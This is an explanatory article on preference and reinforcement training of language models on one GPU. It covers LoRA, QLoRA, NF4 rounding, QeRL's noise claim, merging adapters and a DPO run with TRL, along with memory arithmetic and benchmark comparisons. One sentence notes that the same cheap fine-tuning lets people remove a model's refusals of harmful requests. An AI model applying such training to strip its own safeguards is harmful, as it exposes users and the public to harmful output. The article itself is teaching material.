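# Preference and Reinforcement Training of Language Models on a Single GPU: The Tools, the Quality Lost and Who Gains

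## What preference training is, and why it used to need many GPUs

Preference training changes how a language model behaves by showing it pairs of answers to the same question, with the answer people prefer marked in each pair. It comes late in the making of a chatbot, after developers have *pretrained* the model. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, or parameters (the billions of numbers that make it up), until it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of mostly web text. A pretrained model can do little more than continue a passage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush, then went on to Florida politics, an internet gambling law, plant breeders'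 rights and some calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made from that model by further training, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped.

*Post-training* covers everything developers do to a model after pretraining, and it has usually taken much less computing than pretraining. For DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, Lambert counts 147,000 hours of GPU (graphics card) time for the reinforcement learning, against 2.8 million for pretraining the underlying model. That is about 5 percent, though the share has since grown at the large laboratories. A person with one graphics card can take part because pretraining, the much larger stage, is already done for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and retrain.

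The simplest kind of post-training is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers to questions. The model learns to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but the training program counts only its errors on the answer.

The original form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), followed SFT and involved more steps. People compared pairs of answers, and developers trained a separate *reward model* to predict those comparisons. The language model then wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and training shifted the language model toward answers that scored well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can instead train directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. This method, DPO, needs no separate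 reward model and no sampling of new answers during training. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning still performs slightly better in controlled comparisons, but thinks the data usually matters more than the algorithm.

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method in which the model samples several answers to each prompt, a scorer rates them, and the update pushes the model toward answers that score above their group's average. The scorer is often a program that checks, for example, whether the answer to a maths problem is right, in which case nobody has to collect preferences.

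### Where the memory goes

The usual limit on training a model with a graphics card is the card's memory, or VRAM. Common consumer cards have 16 to 24 GB, while a data-center card such as Nvidia's A100 can have 80 GB.

Running an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 GB of memory, because each weight normally occupies 2 bytes. Training takes far more. In each step, the program runs some text through the model, measures the error, and computes a *gradient* for every weight, a number that gives the direction and strength of the correction. Each gradient takes another 2 bytes. An optimizer, usually Adam or its close variant AdamW, then applies the corrections. It keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, so that a single unusual batch of text has less effect on the model. Each average takes 4 bytes, according to *Memory Requirements* in the manual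 for the DeepSpeed training library.

So *full-parameter training*, which updates every weight, needs 2 + 2 + 8 = 12 bytes per parameter. For 8 billion parameters that is 96 GB, of which the optimizer's averages take up 64 GB.

The 96 GB figure is a low estimate. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) cites a rule of thumb of 16 GB per billion parameters, or 128 GB for the same model. A guide by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, includes the extra 4 bytes per parameter. Many training programs use them to keep a 32-bit copy of each weight, since small corrections can vanish when the computer rounds them to 16 bits.

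The software company Red Hat's (2026) memory estimator gives about 56 GB for supervised fine-tuning of Granite 3.3 2B, a model with roughly a quarter as many parameters, when all values are stored as 32-bit numbers. That estimate includes working memory, which the 12-byte figure excludes.

Classic RLHF needed even more memory. Its usual algorithm, PPO, trains a second network alongside the language model to estimate how well an answer is going. It also uses two frozen models, the reward model and a *reference model*, which is a copy of the starting model that keeps the trained one from drifting too far. If all four have 8 billion parameters and share the same hardware, the two trained networks take 96 GB each and the two frozen models 16 GB each, for a total of 224 GB. DPO needs only the language model and the reference model, and Lambert points out that a developer can compute the reference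 model's probabilities once, before training, and then unload it.

Laboratories use many GPUs for speed as well as memory. For Olmo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the Allen Institute's team tried four learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each correction) for supervised fine-tuning at once, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. The DPO runs used 64 GPUs each, and the best reinforcement-learning run lasted 21 days on 224. At 12 bytes per parameter, the model needs 384 GB, which five 80 GB cards could just hold before any working memory. Most of the other GPUs were there for speed. Someone with a single card can let a run go on for days, but waiting does not help if the model does not fit in memory.

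### Adapters and 4-bit weights

*LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) gets rid of most of the gradient and optimizer memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the model and leave its weight matrices exactly as they were. For each matrix $W$ that they want to change, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, they train two thin matrices, $B$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and use

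$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

in place of $W$. Only $A$ and $B$ need gradients and optimizer averages.

The number $r$ is the *rank*. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while its $A$ and $B$ at rank 32 have 262,144 in total, one sixty-fourth as many. At that rank, training is restricted to changes to $W$ whose columns are all weighted sums of the same 32 columns. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a pretrained model to a new task needs only a low-rank change like this. If $r$ rises to the full rank of $W$, this restriction disappears and the method comes close to full-parameter training.

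Training begins with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so their product is zero and at the first step the model behaves exactly as it did before. The gradient of each matrix contains the other as a factor, as the formulas in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) show, so if both started at zero, neither would ever change.

The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly the adapter acts on the model. Dividing it by $r$ keeps the size of the change roughly steady when someone tries a different rank. Hu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to the first rank they tried and kept it fixed, reasoning that tuning it does about the same thing as tuning the learning rate. Hugging Face's manual page *PEFT Integration* lists ranks from 8 to 64 as typical and suggests an $\alpha$ of twice the rank. The machine-learning writer Raschka warns that the same $\alpha$ can mean different things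 in different software. One variant described in Hugging Face's *LoRA* divides by the square root of $r$ instead, so at rank 64 the same $\alpha$ acts eight times as strongly.

The remaining choice is which matrices to adapt, called the *target layers*. Hu and colleagues adapted only matrices in the attention part of the model, which relates each token to the others in the text. Many people now also adapt the feed-forward matrices, which hold most of the weights. Hugging Face advises that this gives the best results but uses more memory.

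The trained $A$ and $B$ matrices together form the *adapter*, a small file that a user can load on top of the frozen model or merge into it by doing the addition once and saving the result. Hu and colleagues adapted two matrices per layer of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, at rank 4. The adapter took up 35 MB, compared with 350 GB for the model. Training memory fell by less, from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, because the frozen weights still had to be held in memory.

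*Quantization* shrinks the frozen weights by storing each one in fewer bits, typically 4 instead of 16. Each weight is rounded to one of a few allowed values (sixteen for 4 bits), which loses some precision. Training an adapter on top of a frozen 4-bit model is called *QLoRA*. The adapter stays in higher precision because such coarse rounding would erase most of the small corrections made in a training step.

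With an adapter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs much less memory for gradients and the optimizer's averages. Adapting a matrix adds $(d + k) \times r$ parameters. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 36 layers, each with seven suitable matrices whose row and column counts add up to 75,776. At rank 32, that gives 2.4 million adapter parameters per layer and about 87 million in total, roughly 1 percent of the model. If the program stores the adapter in 32-bit numbers, each parameter takes 4 bytes, its gradient 4 and its two averages 8 together. At 16 bytes per parameter, the adapter needs about 1.4 GB.

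| Memory for 8 billion parameters | Full-parameter training | LoRA on a 16-bit model | LoRA on a 4-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 16 GB | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| Adapter weights | none | 0.35 GB | 0.35 GB |
| Gradients | 16 GB | 0.35 GB | 0.35 GB |
| Optimizer averages | 64 GB | 0.7 GB | 0.7 GB |
| Total | 96 GB | 17.4 GB | 5.4 GB |

LoRA alone lets preference training fit on a 24 GB card, and adding 4-bit weights lets it fit on a 16 GB card with memory to spare.

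### What the sum leaves out

The spare memory matters because the table covers only what stays in memory throughout the run. As text passes through the model, the program must also save intermediate results, called *activations*, to compute the gradients. Adapters barely reduce the memory activations take, which grows with the length of the text and the number of examples in a batch. For long texts, according to DeepSpeed's manual, activations can take as much memory as the weights, gradients and optimizer averages combined.

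By EleutherAI's formulas, storing every activation for a single example of 2,048 tokens would take about 34 GB in a model with the dimensions of Qwen3-8B. Most of that is attention scores, which current software seldom stores, and without them the figure is about 10 GB. *Activation checkpointing*, which discards nearly all the activations and recomputes them when they are needed, reduces it to about 0.6 GB. By EleutherAI's count, this adds at most one extra pass through the model, or a third more arithmetic per step. The memory saved is usually worth the extra arithmetic on a single GPU.

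The output scores also take up memory. For every token, Qwen3-8B produces one number for each of the roughly 152,000 entries in its vocabulary. In 32-bit numbers, the scores for 2,048 tokens need about 3.3 GB, including the allowance Red Hat makes for temporary copies in supervised fine-tuning. This is more than twice as much as the whole adapter with its gradients and averages. Adding the scores and the 0.6 GB of activations to the 5.4 GB in the table gives a little over 9 GB, which still fits on a 16 GB card.

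Memory use also depends on the method and the software. Reinforcement learning requires the model to generate text, during which it keeps a cache of results for all the tokens so far. This cache grows with the number and length of the answers, so it can become the main obstacle in GRPO, which needs many answers. Loading can also be a problem because Red Hat's software puts the unquantized model on the GPU before quantizing it. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore briefly needs its full 16 GB, even if training would use much less.

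Adapters do not reduce the computation, either. Hu and colleagues measured a 25 percent speed-up on GPT-3, but they had spread that model over many GPUs. He and colleagues point out that LoRA adds computation, because the program multiplies by $A$ and $B$ as well as $W$, and that the slowdown is most noticeable on a single GPU.

By this arithmetic, one person can run the training, but the result may not be as good. Researchers have found evidence that an adapter of 87 million numbers on top of rounded weights can teach a model everything that full-parameter training would, and also evidence that it falls short on some tasks and changes behaviour in ways that the full method does not. Those who gain include both students who want to study how a model goes wrong and people who want a model that no longer refuses harmful requests, since the same few gigabytes are enough for either.

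## QLoRA and QeRL: training on top of a 4-bit model

By early 2023 people could run large language models with 4-bit weights, but attempts to train models in that form failed. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) kept the 4-bit weights frozen and trained a 16-bit adapter alongside them. Fine-tuning Meta's largest LLaMA model, which has 65 billion parameters, had taken more than 780 GB of GPU memory. With QLoRA it fitted on one professional card with 48 GB.

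Besides freezing and rounding the weights, Dettmers and colleagues found a better way to choose the rounded values and two smaller ways to save memory.

### Rounding to a bell curve

Rounding weights to 4 bits requires choosing sixteen allowed values. Spacing them evenly wastes precision, because a trained model's weights follow a roughly normal distribution around zero, and an even grid has as many levels for the rare large weights as for the many near zero.

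*NF4*, or 4-bit NormalFloat, spaces the levels so that each would receive about the same number of weights if the weights followed the bell curve exactly. To find the levels, Dettmers and colleagues cut the curve into slices of equal probability, took the midpoint between each cut and the next, and scaled the results so that the largest was 1. They treated the negative and positive halves separately so that zero would itself be a level. To three decimals, the sixteen values are:

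−1, −0.696, −0.525, −0.395, −0.284, −0.185, −0.091, 0, 0.080, 0.161, 0.246, 0.338, 0.441, 0.563, 0.723, 1

Near zero, neighbouring levels are 0.08 or 0.09 apart, and at the two ends about 0.3. Evenly spaced levels would be 0.133 apart everywhere.

To round a matrix, the program takes 64 weights at a time, divides them by the largest absolute value in the block, and replaces each result with the nearest level. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.12. Five of its weights might come out like this:

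| Weight | Divided by 0.12 | Nearest level | Value after rounding | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.120 | 1.000 | 1 | 0.1200 | 0 |
| 0.031 | 0.258 | 0.246 | 0.0295 | 0.0015 |
| 0.003 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 | 0.0030 |
| −0.018 | −0.150 | −0.185 | −0.0222 | 0.0042 |
| −0.100 | −0.833 | −0.696 | −0.0835 | 0.0165 |

The biggest error falls on a large weight, and a bell curve has few of those.

Real weights come close to this assumption. When Dettmers and colleagues tested each neuron's weights in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, 7.5 percent of neurons failed a normality test that would reject 5 percent even if all the weights were perfectly normal. They also compared formats by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). Averaged over models from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, perplexity was 27.4 with NF4, 29.5 with the best ordinary 4-bit floating-point format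 and 34.3 with evenly spaced integers.

Adapter training narrowed the difference between the number formats. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, fine-tuned LLaMA models averaged 53.1 percent with NF4, 52.2 percent with ordinary 4-bit floats and 53.0 percent with 16-bit weights.

### Smaller savings, and gradients through frozen weights

The program must also store each block's scale, 0.12 in the example. A 32-bit scale shared by 64 weights adds half a bit per weight. *Double quantization* also rounds the scales to 8 bits each, in groups of 256 that share one 32-bit number. This reduces the overhead to 8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) = 0.127 bits per weight, saving about 3 GB on a 65-billion-parameter model.

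*Paged optimizers* keep a brief spike in memory use from ending a training run. One unusually long text can push a run that otherwise fits over the card's limit. Paging moves the optimizer's running averages to the computer's ordinary memory when the card runs short, and brings them back when the update needs them. LLaMA 33B does not quite fit on a 24 GB card without this. Dettmers and colleagues found no slowdown for the 65B model on a 48 GB card, though they did not measure when paging would start to slow training.

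Training through rounded weights sounds as if it should fail, because a function that jumps between sixteen values has a slope of zero almost everywhere. The gradient therefore gives no direction in which to correct a rounded weight. QLoRA never needs that gradient. Each time a layer runs, the program converts its 4-bit weights back into a 16-bit matrix $\hat{W}$, multiplies with it and discards it. With the adapter added, the layer turns its input $x$ into

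$$y = \hat{W}x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx.$$

Let $g$ be the gradient of the error $E$ with respect to the output $y$. The adapter's two gradients are then

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial B} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\, g\,(Ax)^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial A} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B^\top g\, x^\top,$$

and the layer before this one receives

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial x} = \hat{W}^\top g + \frac{\alpha}{r}A^\top B^\top g.$$

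Backpropagation treats the frozen weights as constants, so training doesn't require differentiating the rounding. But the adapter is trained to correct the quantized weights $\hat{W}$, not the original $W$, which causes problems when someone exports the result.

### Guanaco

Dettmers and colleagues demonstrated QLoRA by training Guanaco, a family of chatbots made from LLaMA models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. They used supervised training on 9,209 conversations from OpenAssistant, a dataset that volunteers wrote and ranked. The 65B model took 24 hours to train on one professional GPU, and the 33B model took less than 12 hours on a consumer card with 24 GB of memory.

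The QLoRA paper used GPT-4 to score each model's answers out of ten alongside those of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Guanaco 65B reached 99.3 percent of ChatGPT's score, the 33B model 97.8 percent, the 13B model 90.4 percent and the 7B model 87.0 percent.

These scores come from eighty questions, and the 99.3 has a margin of error of 4.4 points either way. GPT-4 favoured the answer it saw first, so Guanaco 65B scored 101.9 percent when its answer came first and 96.7 when ChatGPT's did. GPT-4's choices also agreed only weakly with those of human raters, who ranked the 7B model third of eight systems, while GPT-4 ranked it last. On a larger set of 953 questions, GPT-4 ranked ChatGPT slightly ahead of Guanaco 65B.

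Training a model to sound like an assistant also doesn't necessarily make it more knowledgeable. Guanaco 65B scored 62.2 percent on MMLU, slightly below the 63.4 percent of the LLaMA model it came from, and it called 1833 a prime number (it is 3 × 13 × 47).

The claim that QLoRA matches full-parameter training has narrower support than the chatbot results suggest. Dettmers and colleagues themselves compared the two only up to 3 billion parameters and acknowledged that they had not established a match at 33 or 65 billion. In their one comparison at 11 billion, full-parameter training scored 62.0 on a test of following instructions, 16-bit LoRA 60.7 and QLoRA 60.9. If that gap is real, it came from the adapter, not the rounding. They gave good evidence that 4-bit weights reduce quality little beyond any loss from the adapter, at least in supervised training.

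### 4-bit weights in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the model must write *rollouts*, complete answers for the scorer to rate, and this can take up much of the training time. NF4 slows this down because each 4-bit code is a position in a table, so the GPU has to unpack the code, look up the value and scale it before it can multiply. *QeRL* (2025), by researchers at Nvidia, MIT, the University of Hong Kong and Tsinghua University, reports that NF4 slows rollouts by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

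QeRL keeps the frozen 4-bit model and the 16-bit adapter but replaces NF4 with Nvidia's NVFP4 format. Each weight is a 4-bit floating-point number with a sign and one of eight magnitudes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6). Every 16 weights share an 8-bit scale, and the whole matrix shares a 32-bit one. Nvidia's Blackwell chips support the format in hardware. On the older H100, the researchers used Marlin, a set of GPU routines for 4-bit weights.

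Small weights also speed up generation because the GPU has to read every weight from its memory to write each new token, and with a large model it spends much of its time waiting for them. The measured gains grow with model size. In one test on an H100, a 3B model went from 151 to 157 tokens per second, while a 7B model ran 1.3 times as fast and a 32B model 1.8 times. The gain for a whole training step was smaller, and for the 7B model the paper's measurements range from 1.1 to 1.5 times.

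The method used 40 to 50 percent as much total memory as ordinary LoRA. The weights of the 32B model shrank from 62.3 to 20.7 GB, so the researchers could train it with GRPO on a single 80 GB H100, where the 16-bit version ran out of memory. They ran only the speed tests on one GPU, and trained the models whose accuracy they reported on eight H100s.

The memory saving also depends on the software. When Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, tried to load a 32B NVFP4 model on an H100, the generation program converted the weights back to 16 bits, or about 64 GB. The QeRL runs show that an H100 can use the format with the right routines, although Verma concluded that it needs a Blackwell card. Users therefore have to check that memory use fell.

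### Accuracy, and the case for noise

More surprisingly, *QeRL* claims that the rounding improved the training. It reports these percentages of correct answers. The GSM8K columns cover school-level word problems, and the others are averages over four harder maths tests, for which the researchers used DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

| Training method | 3B, GSM8K | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, four tests | 14B, four tests | 32B, four tests |
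|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (16-bit model) | 61.2 | 76.3 | 28.9 | 36.0 | 39.7 |
| Adapter on 16-bit weights | 76.1 | 88.1 | 35.7 | 40.2 | 42.2 |
| Adapter on NF4 (QLoRA) | 76.1 | 85.0 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Adapter on MXFP4 | 73.4 | 86.4 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Adapter on NVFP4 | 83.3 | 88.5 | 37.0 | 40.5 | 41.4 |
| Adapter on NVFP4 with extra noise (QeRL) | 83.7 | 90.8 | 36.4 | 42.0 | 45.6 |
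| Full-parameter training | 84.4 | 91.2 | 37.3 | 43.3 | 46.2 |

On the 3B model, QeRL beat the 16-bit adapter by 7.6 points and came within 0.7 points of full-parameter training. On the 7B model, it averaged 36.4 across four tests, against 35.7 for the 16-bit adapter. Most of that small lead comes from a 2.2-point difference on AIME 2024, which has thirty problems, so the difference there is less than one problem.

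The researchers' explanation is *exploration*. Rounding errors pass through the layers into the output scores and make the model's probabilities flatter. They measured this as *entropy*,

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$. A model that gives one token 90 percent and another 10 percent has an entropy of 0.33, and at 80 and 20 percent it has 0.50. Flatter probabilities produce more varied answers. Variety could matter in GRPO, which learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail. If a model solves a problem 5 percent of the time, a group of eight answers contains no success 66 percent of the time. If more varied answers doubled the success rate, that would fall to 43 percent.

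Rounding noise never changes during training, while exploration is usually worth most at the beginning. The QeRL team therefore added random noise on a schedule. They divided training into ten stages. The first has only the rounding noise, and from the second on, the program draws new random numbers of typical size $\sigma$ each time and adds them to the scaling factors that normalize each layer's input. This has the same effect as disturbing the weights but leaves the 4-bit values alone. The size follows

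$$\sigma(k) = \sigma_{\text{start}}\left(\frac{\sigma_{\text{end}}}{\sigma_{\text{start}}}\right)^{\frac{k-1}{K-1}},$$

where $k$ is the stage, counted from zero, and $K$ is the number of stages. With a start of 0.01 and an end of 0.0005, each stage has about 72 percent of the noise of the one before. By the last stage $\sigma$ is about 0.0007.

### Testing the exploration claim

The other 4-bit formats in the table did not beat the 16-bit adapter, though they would be expected to if rounding noise in itself helped. NF4 equalled the adapter on the 3B model and fell 3.1 points behind it on the 7B. MXFP4 gives stronger evidence, because before training it lowered the 3B model's score by 1.4 points, close to the 1.8 for NVFP4, so the two disturbed the model by similar amounts. After training they were ten points apart, with MXFP4 below the 16-bit adapter and NVFP4 above it. The kind of noise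 may matter, but variation between training runs could produce the same gap, and the table has no error bars.

The scheduled noise had mixed results. It added 0.4 points for the 3B model and 4.2 for the 32B, but lowered the 7B model's average on the four tests by 0.6.

The learning rates also differed, which may account for much of the result. *QeRL* trained the 4-bit models at a learning rate of 0.00001 and the 16-bit adapters at half that, because the 16-bit runs collapsed late in training at higher rates. Reward on the harder problems began to climb after about 200 steps for QeRL and after more than 500 for the 16-bit adapter, roughly as expected from the higher learning rate alone. When both used the same low rate, QeRL was only marginally ahead. The researchers credit the noise with keeping training stable at the higher rate, which would be an advantage, but a different one from finding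 better strategies. Sampling from the 16-bit model at a higher temperature, which also flattens its probabilities, would have separated the two explanations, but none of the ablations does this.

Later experiments have not found the gain. Kumar, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Quantization on Large Reasoning Model Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 8B on maths problems with GRPO. QLoRA scored 0.240 against 0.307 for 16-bit training on the smallest model, and 0.556 against 0.594 on the largest. It matched 16-bit training only at 4B. Their 16-bit runs did not use adapters, so the shortfall could come from the adapter, the rounding or both.

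Verma compared the two directly by training adapters on the same 32B model for 100 steps over NF4 and over 16-bit weights. The 4-bit version scored 91.7 percent on GSM8K and the 16-bit version 92.1. On AIME 2024, averaged over four random seeds, the 4-bit version scored 52.5 percent and the 16-bit version 50.0. An earlier result from a single seed had put the 16-bit version 6.7 points ahead, but Verma withdrew it when the other seeds reversed the order. The same caution applies to a 7B comparison decided by less than one problem. Since the untrained 32B model already scored 47.5 percent on AIME 2024, Verma's short runs could not have shown much benefit from quantization noise.

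Other groups have tested related forms of rounding. *EpiLoRA* (2026) found no gain from 8-bit rollouts in reinforcement learning with adapters. Over nine runs, they scored 0.3 points below 16-bit rollouts, well within the margin of error. *miniTE* (2026), to which Nvidia also contributed, used NVFP4 to train a 30B model without adapters, rounding both the weights and the activations in most of its feed-forward computation. The model averaged 54.6 percent over five tests, against 58.8 percent with 16-bit training. Changes to the arithmetic raised the average to 56.4 percent.

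None of these groups repeated QeRL's exact combination of NVFP4, an adapter and scheduled noise, so their results do not refute its findings. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version of *QeRL* now limits the exploration claim to reinforcement learning with LoRA. The savings in memory and rollout time are better supported than the extra accuracy, and they are enough reason to use the method on a single GPU.

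### Merging and exporting the result

After training, the user has a 4-bit model and a separate adapter. Running the two together gives exactly the model that training produced, but is slower than running a merged model. It took 24 percent more time per generated token in one test in *Scale-QLoRA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Many people therefore merge the adapter, and the result depends on which weights they add it to.

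Users can convert the 4-bit weights back to 16 bits and add the adapter to them. QLoRA does this to run the model, according to *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024). Merging this way keeps the trained behaviour, but the result is four times as large as the 4-bit model, so the memory saving is lost.

They can instead add the adapter to the original 16-bit weights, which have not been rounded to 4 bits. But the adapter was trained on the rounded weights, so part of what it learned corrects for rounding, and that correction becomes an error on the original weights. In the hand-worked example, an adapter that learned to pull −0.0835 back toward −0.100 would push the original weight past −0.100.

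*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B in NVFP4 and in 16 bits, without further training, and found the 4-bit version 3.8 points lower on GSM8K and 1.3 points lower on MMLU. These differences give a rough idea of how much scores could change when an adapter trained on a 4-bit model is merged into the original weights. The merge removes the quantization error, and whether the model gets better or worse depends on how much the adapter had come to rely on that error.

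The worst losses come from merging the adapter into the model and then rounding to 4 bits again. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B in NVFP4 to sort bank customers' questions into 77 categories. Accuracy fell from 93.0 percent to 55.6 percent after merging and rounding, compared with 49.2 percent for the model without fine-tuning. On a 30B Qwen model, the same step erased the gain from fine-tuning, leaving accuracy at 69.5 percent, compared with 69.6 percent without fine-tuning.

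The first table shows why. Rounding changed a weight of 0.031 to 0.0295, one of the levels. The adapter must add more than 0.0055 to move it up to the next level. If it adds 0.002, the merged weight is 0.0315, which rounds back to 0.0295. An adapter makes small changes to many weights, and rounding can cancel nearly all of them. *QuRL*, a paper on faster rollouts, describes a similar problem during reinforcement learning, where the changes between steps are too small to alter the rounded copy of the model.

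More careful rounding recovers most of the loss. GPTQ, which uses sample text to adjust later weights to offset rounding errors in earlier ones, kept 94 percent of the fine-tuning gain on the bank questions, while plain rounding kept 15 percent. The loss was also much smaller, at most 3.6 points, on two very large models in the MXFP4 format, gpt-oss-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Li and colleagues could not attribute that to the format, because the models differed in many other ways.

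Training can also avoid the loss from merging. *QA-LoRA* (2023) shapes the adapter so that it merges exactly into the offsets that integer formats store next to the weights. Li and colleagues propose Scale-QLoRA, which trains only the block scales and leaves the 4-bit codes unchanged, so merging loses nothing. It scored 93.7 percent on the bank questions, and an adapter trained with the final rounding applied at every step scored about the same, at 93.0 percent.

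Training in 16 bits and rounding only once, at the end, usually loses less, because the weights do not start out exactly on the 4-bit levels and a small change can still move some of them to a different level. *QATFactory* (2026) measured a drop from 52.1 to 48.1 percent when an 8B Qwen model was rounded to NVFP4 after reinforcement learning. When training had included the rounding, the score was 50.8 percent. In the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, rounding a trained 8B model to 4 bits lowered its score from 0.594 to between 0.574 and 0.581, still better than the 0.556 they got by training on 4-bit weights from the start. Their 0.6B model lost more than half of its gains from training when rounded, and QLoRA scored slightly higher.

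## TRL with PEFT: a DPO run on one graphics card

Users can build a QLoRA run from three existing libraries. Hugging Face, whose website hosts open-weight models and datasets, maintains two of them, both in Python. *PEFT* (parameter-efficient fine-tuning) freezes a model, inserts the matrices $A$ and $B$ into the layers the user chooses, and later saves or merges them. *TRL* reads the data, computes the loss and updates the weights that remain trainable. The user passes TRL a short description of the adapter; without it, TRL trains every weight. The third library, bitsandbytes, does the 4-bit rounding.

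TRL covers more than 75 post-training methods and gets 3 million downloads a month, according to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026). Version 1.0 came out in March 2026, and the library has since reached at least 1.10. Hugging Face promises to keep the DPO trainer's interface stable, which matters to projects such as Unsloth that build on TRL. In its own comparison of TRL with eight other libraries, Hugging Face rates it well for a single user, because it runs on one GPU with ordinary software, and less well for very large runs.

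### The loss, term by term

DPO starts from the same goal as RLHF. For a prompt $x$, the model in training (the *policy*, $\pi_\theta$) should write answers $y$ that earn a high reward $r$ without straying far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. RLHF therefore maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of straying. This problem has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving that for the reward gives

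$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

So anyone who has the best policy and the reference model can work out the reward, up to a constant. Rafailov and colleagues used this to do without a reward model. Reward models usually assume that people prefer answer $y^+$ to $y^-$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. When the formula above replaces the reward, $Z(x)$ cancels, because both answers have the same prompt. What remains is the loss in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*:

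$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

The first logarithm measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. The quantity inside $\sigma$ is the *margin*. Each log-probability is a sum over the tokens of the answer, so long answers have very negative ones. Suppose one pair has these values:

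| Log-probability | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | −40 | −50 |
| Reference model | −42 | −49 |
| Difference | +2 | −1 |

The gap between the two differences is 3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 0.3. Since $\sigma(0.3) = 0.574$, the loss is $-\log 0.574 = 0.554$. On the first step, when the policy and the reference model are identical, every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.693.

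The direction of the update follows from the derivatives. With $m$ for the margin,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)} = -\beta\,(1-\sigma(m)) = -0.043, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)} = +0.043.$$

Training pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down with equal force. The push weakens as the margin grows, and at a margin of 3 it is about a ninth as strong. Reaching that margin takes a gap of 30 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and a gap of 300 when $\beta$ is 0.01, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model before the push from a pair fades.

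Only the gap counts. If the policy's log-probabilities in the example were −90 and −100, both answers would be far less likely than under the reference model, and the loss would still be 0.554. Hugging Face notes that DPO typically works by making rejected answers less likely, more than by making preferred ones likelier. The training log of a 7B model, alignment-handbook's *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, shows a more extreme case. On held-out pairs, the average log-probability of the rejected answers fell from about −252 to −404, and that of the preferred answers also fell, from about −250 to −336. (The starting values are worked back from the logged rewards.)

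### A run, step by step

Take Qwen3-8B again, a 16 GB card, and a file of pairs, each with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one.

First, TRL loads the model and bitsandbytes rounds its weights to the 4-bit NF4 format, which shrinks them to about 4 GB. The user has to request this. If the user gives the DPO trainer only the model's name, it loads the 8 billion weights as 32-bit numbers, which take 32 GB. The trainer also ignores the 4-bit setting if the user has already loaded the model. Hugging Face describes QLoRA as a way to fine-tune models like Llama-70B on one consumer GPU, but that is too optimistic for a 24 GB card, since 70 billion weights take 35 GB even at 4 bits.

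Next, PEFT attaches the adapter. Several of Hugging Face's examples leave out the feed-forward matrices. One adapts all four attention matrices in each layer, and another adapts only the query and value matrices. On Qwen3-8B at rank 32, adapting only the query and value matrices gives 15 million trainable parameters, compared with 87 million for all seven attention and feed-forward matrices.

The program then computes four log-probabilities for each pair, two from the policy and two from the reference model. In full-parameter training, the model changes at every step, so the program needs a second copy for the reference scores or has to compute them all in advance. With an adapter, the starting model stays in memory because its weights are frozen and the adapter adds a separate term in each layer. The program runs the pair with the adapter on, then switches it off and runs the pair again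 to get the reference scores. This avoids loading a second copy, which for this model saves 4 GB in 4-bit form or 16 GB in 16-bit form.

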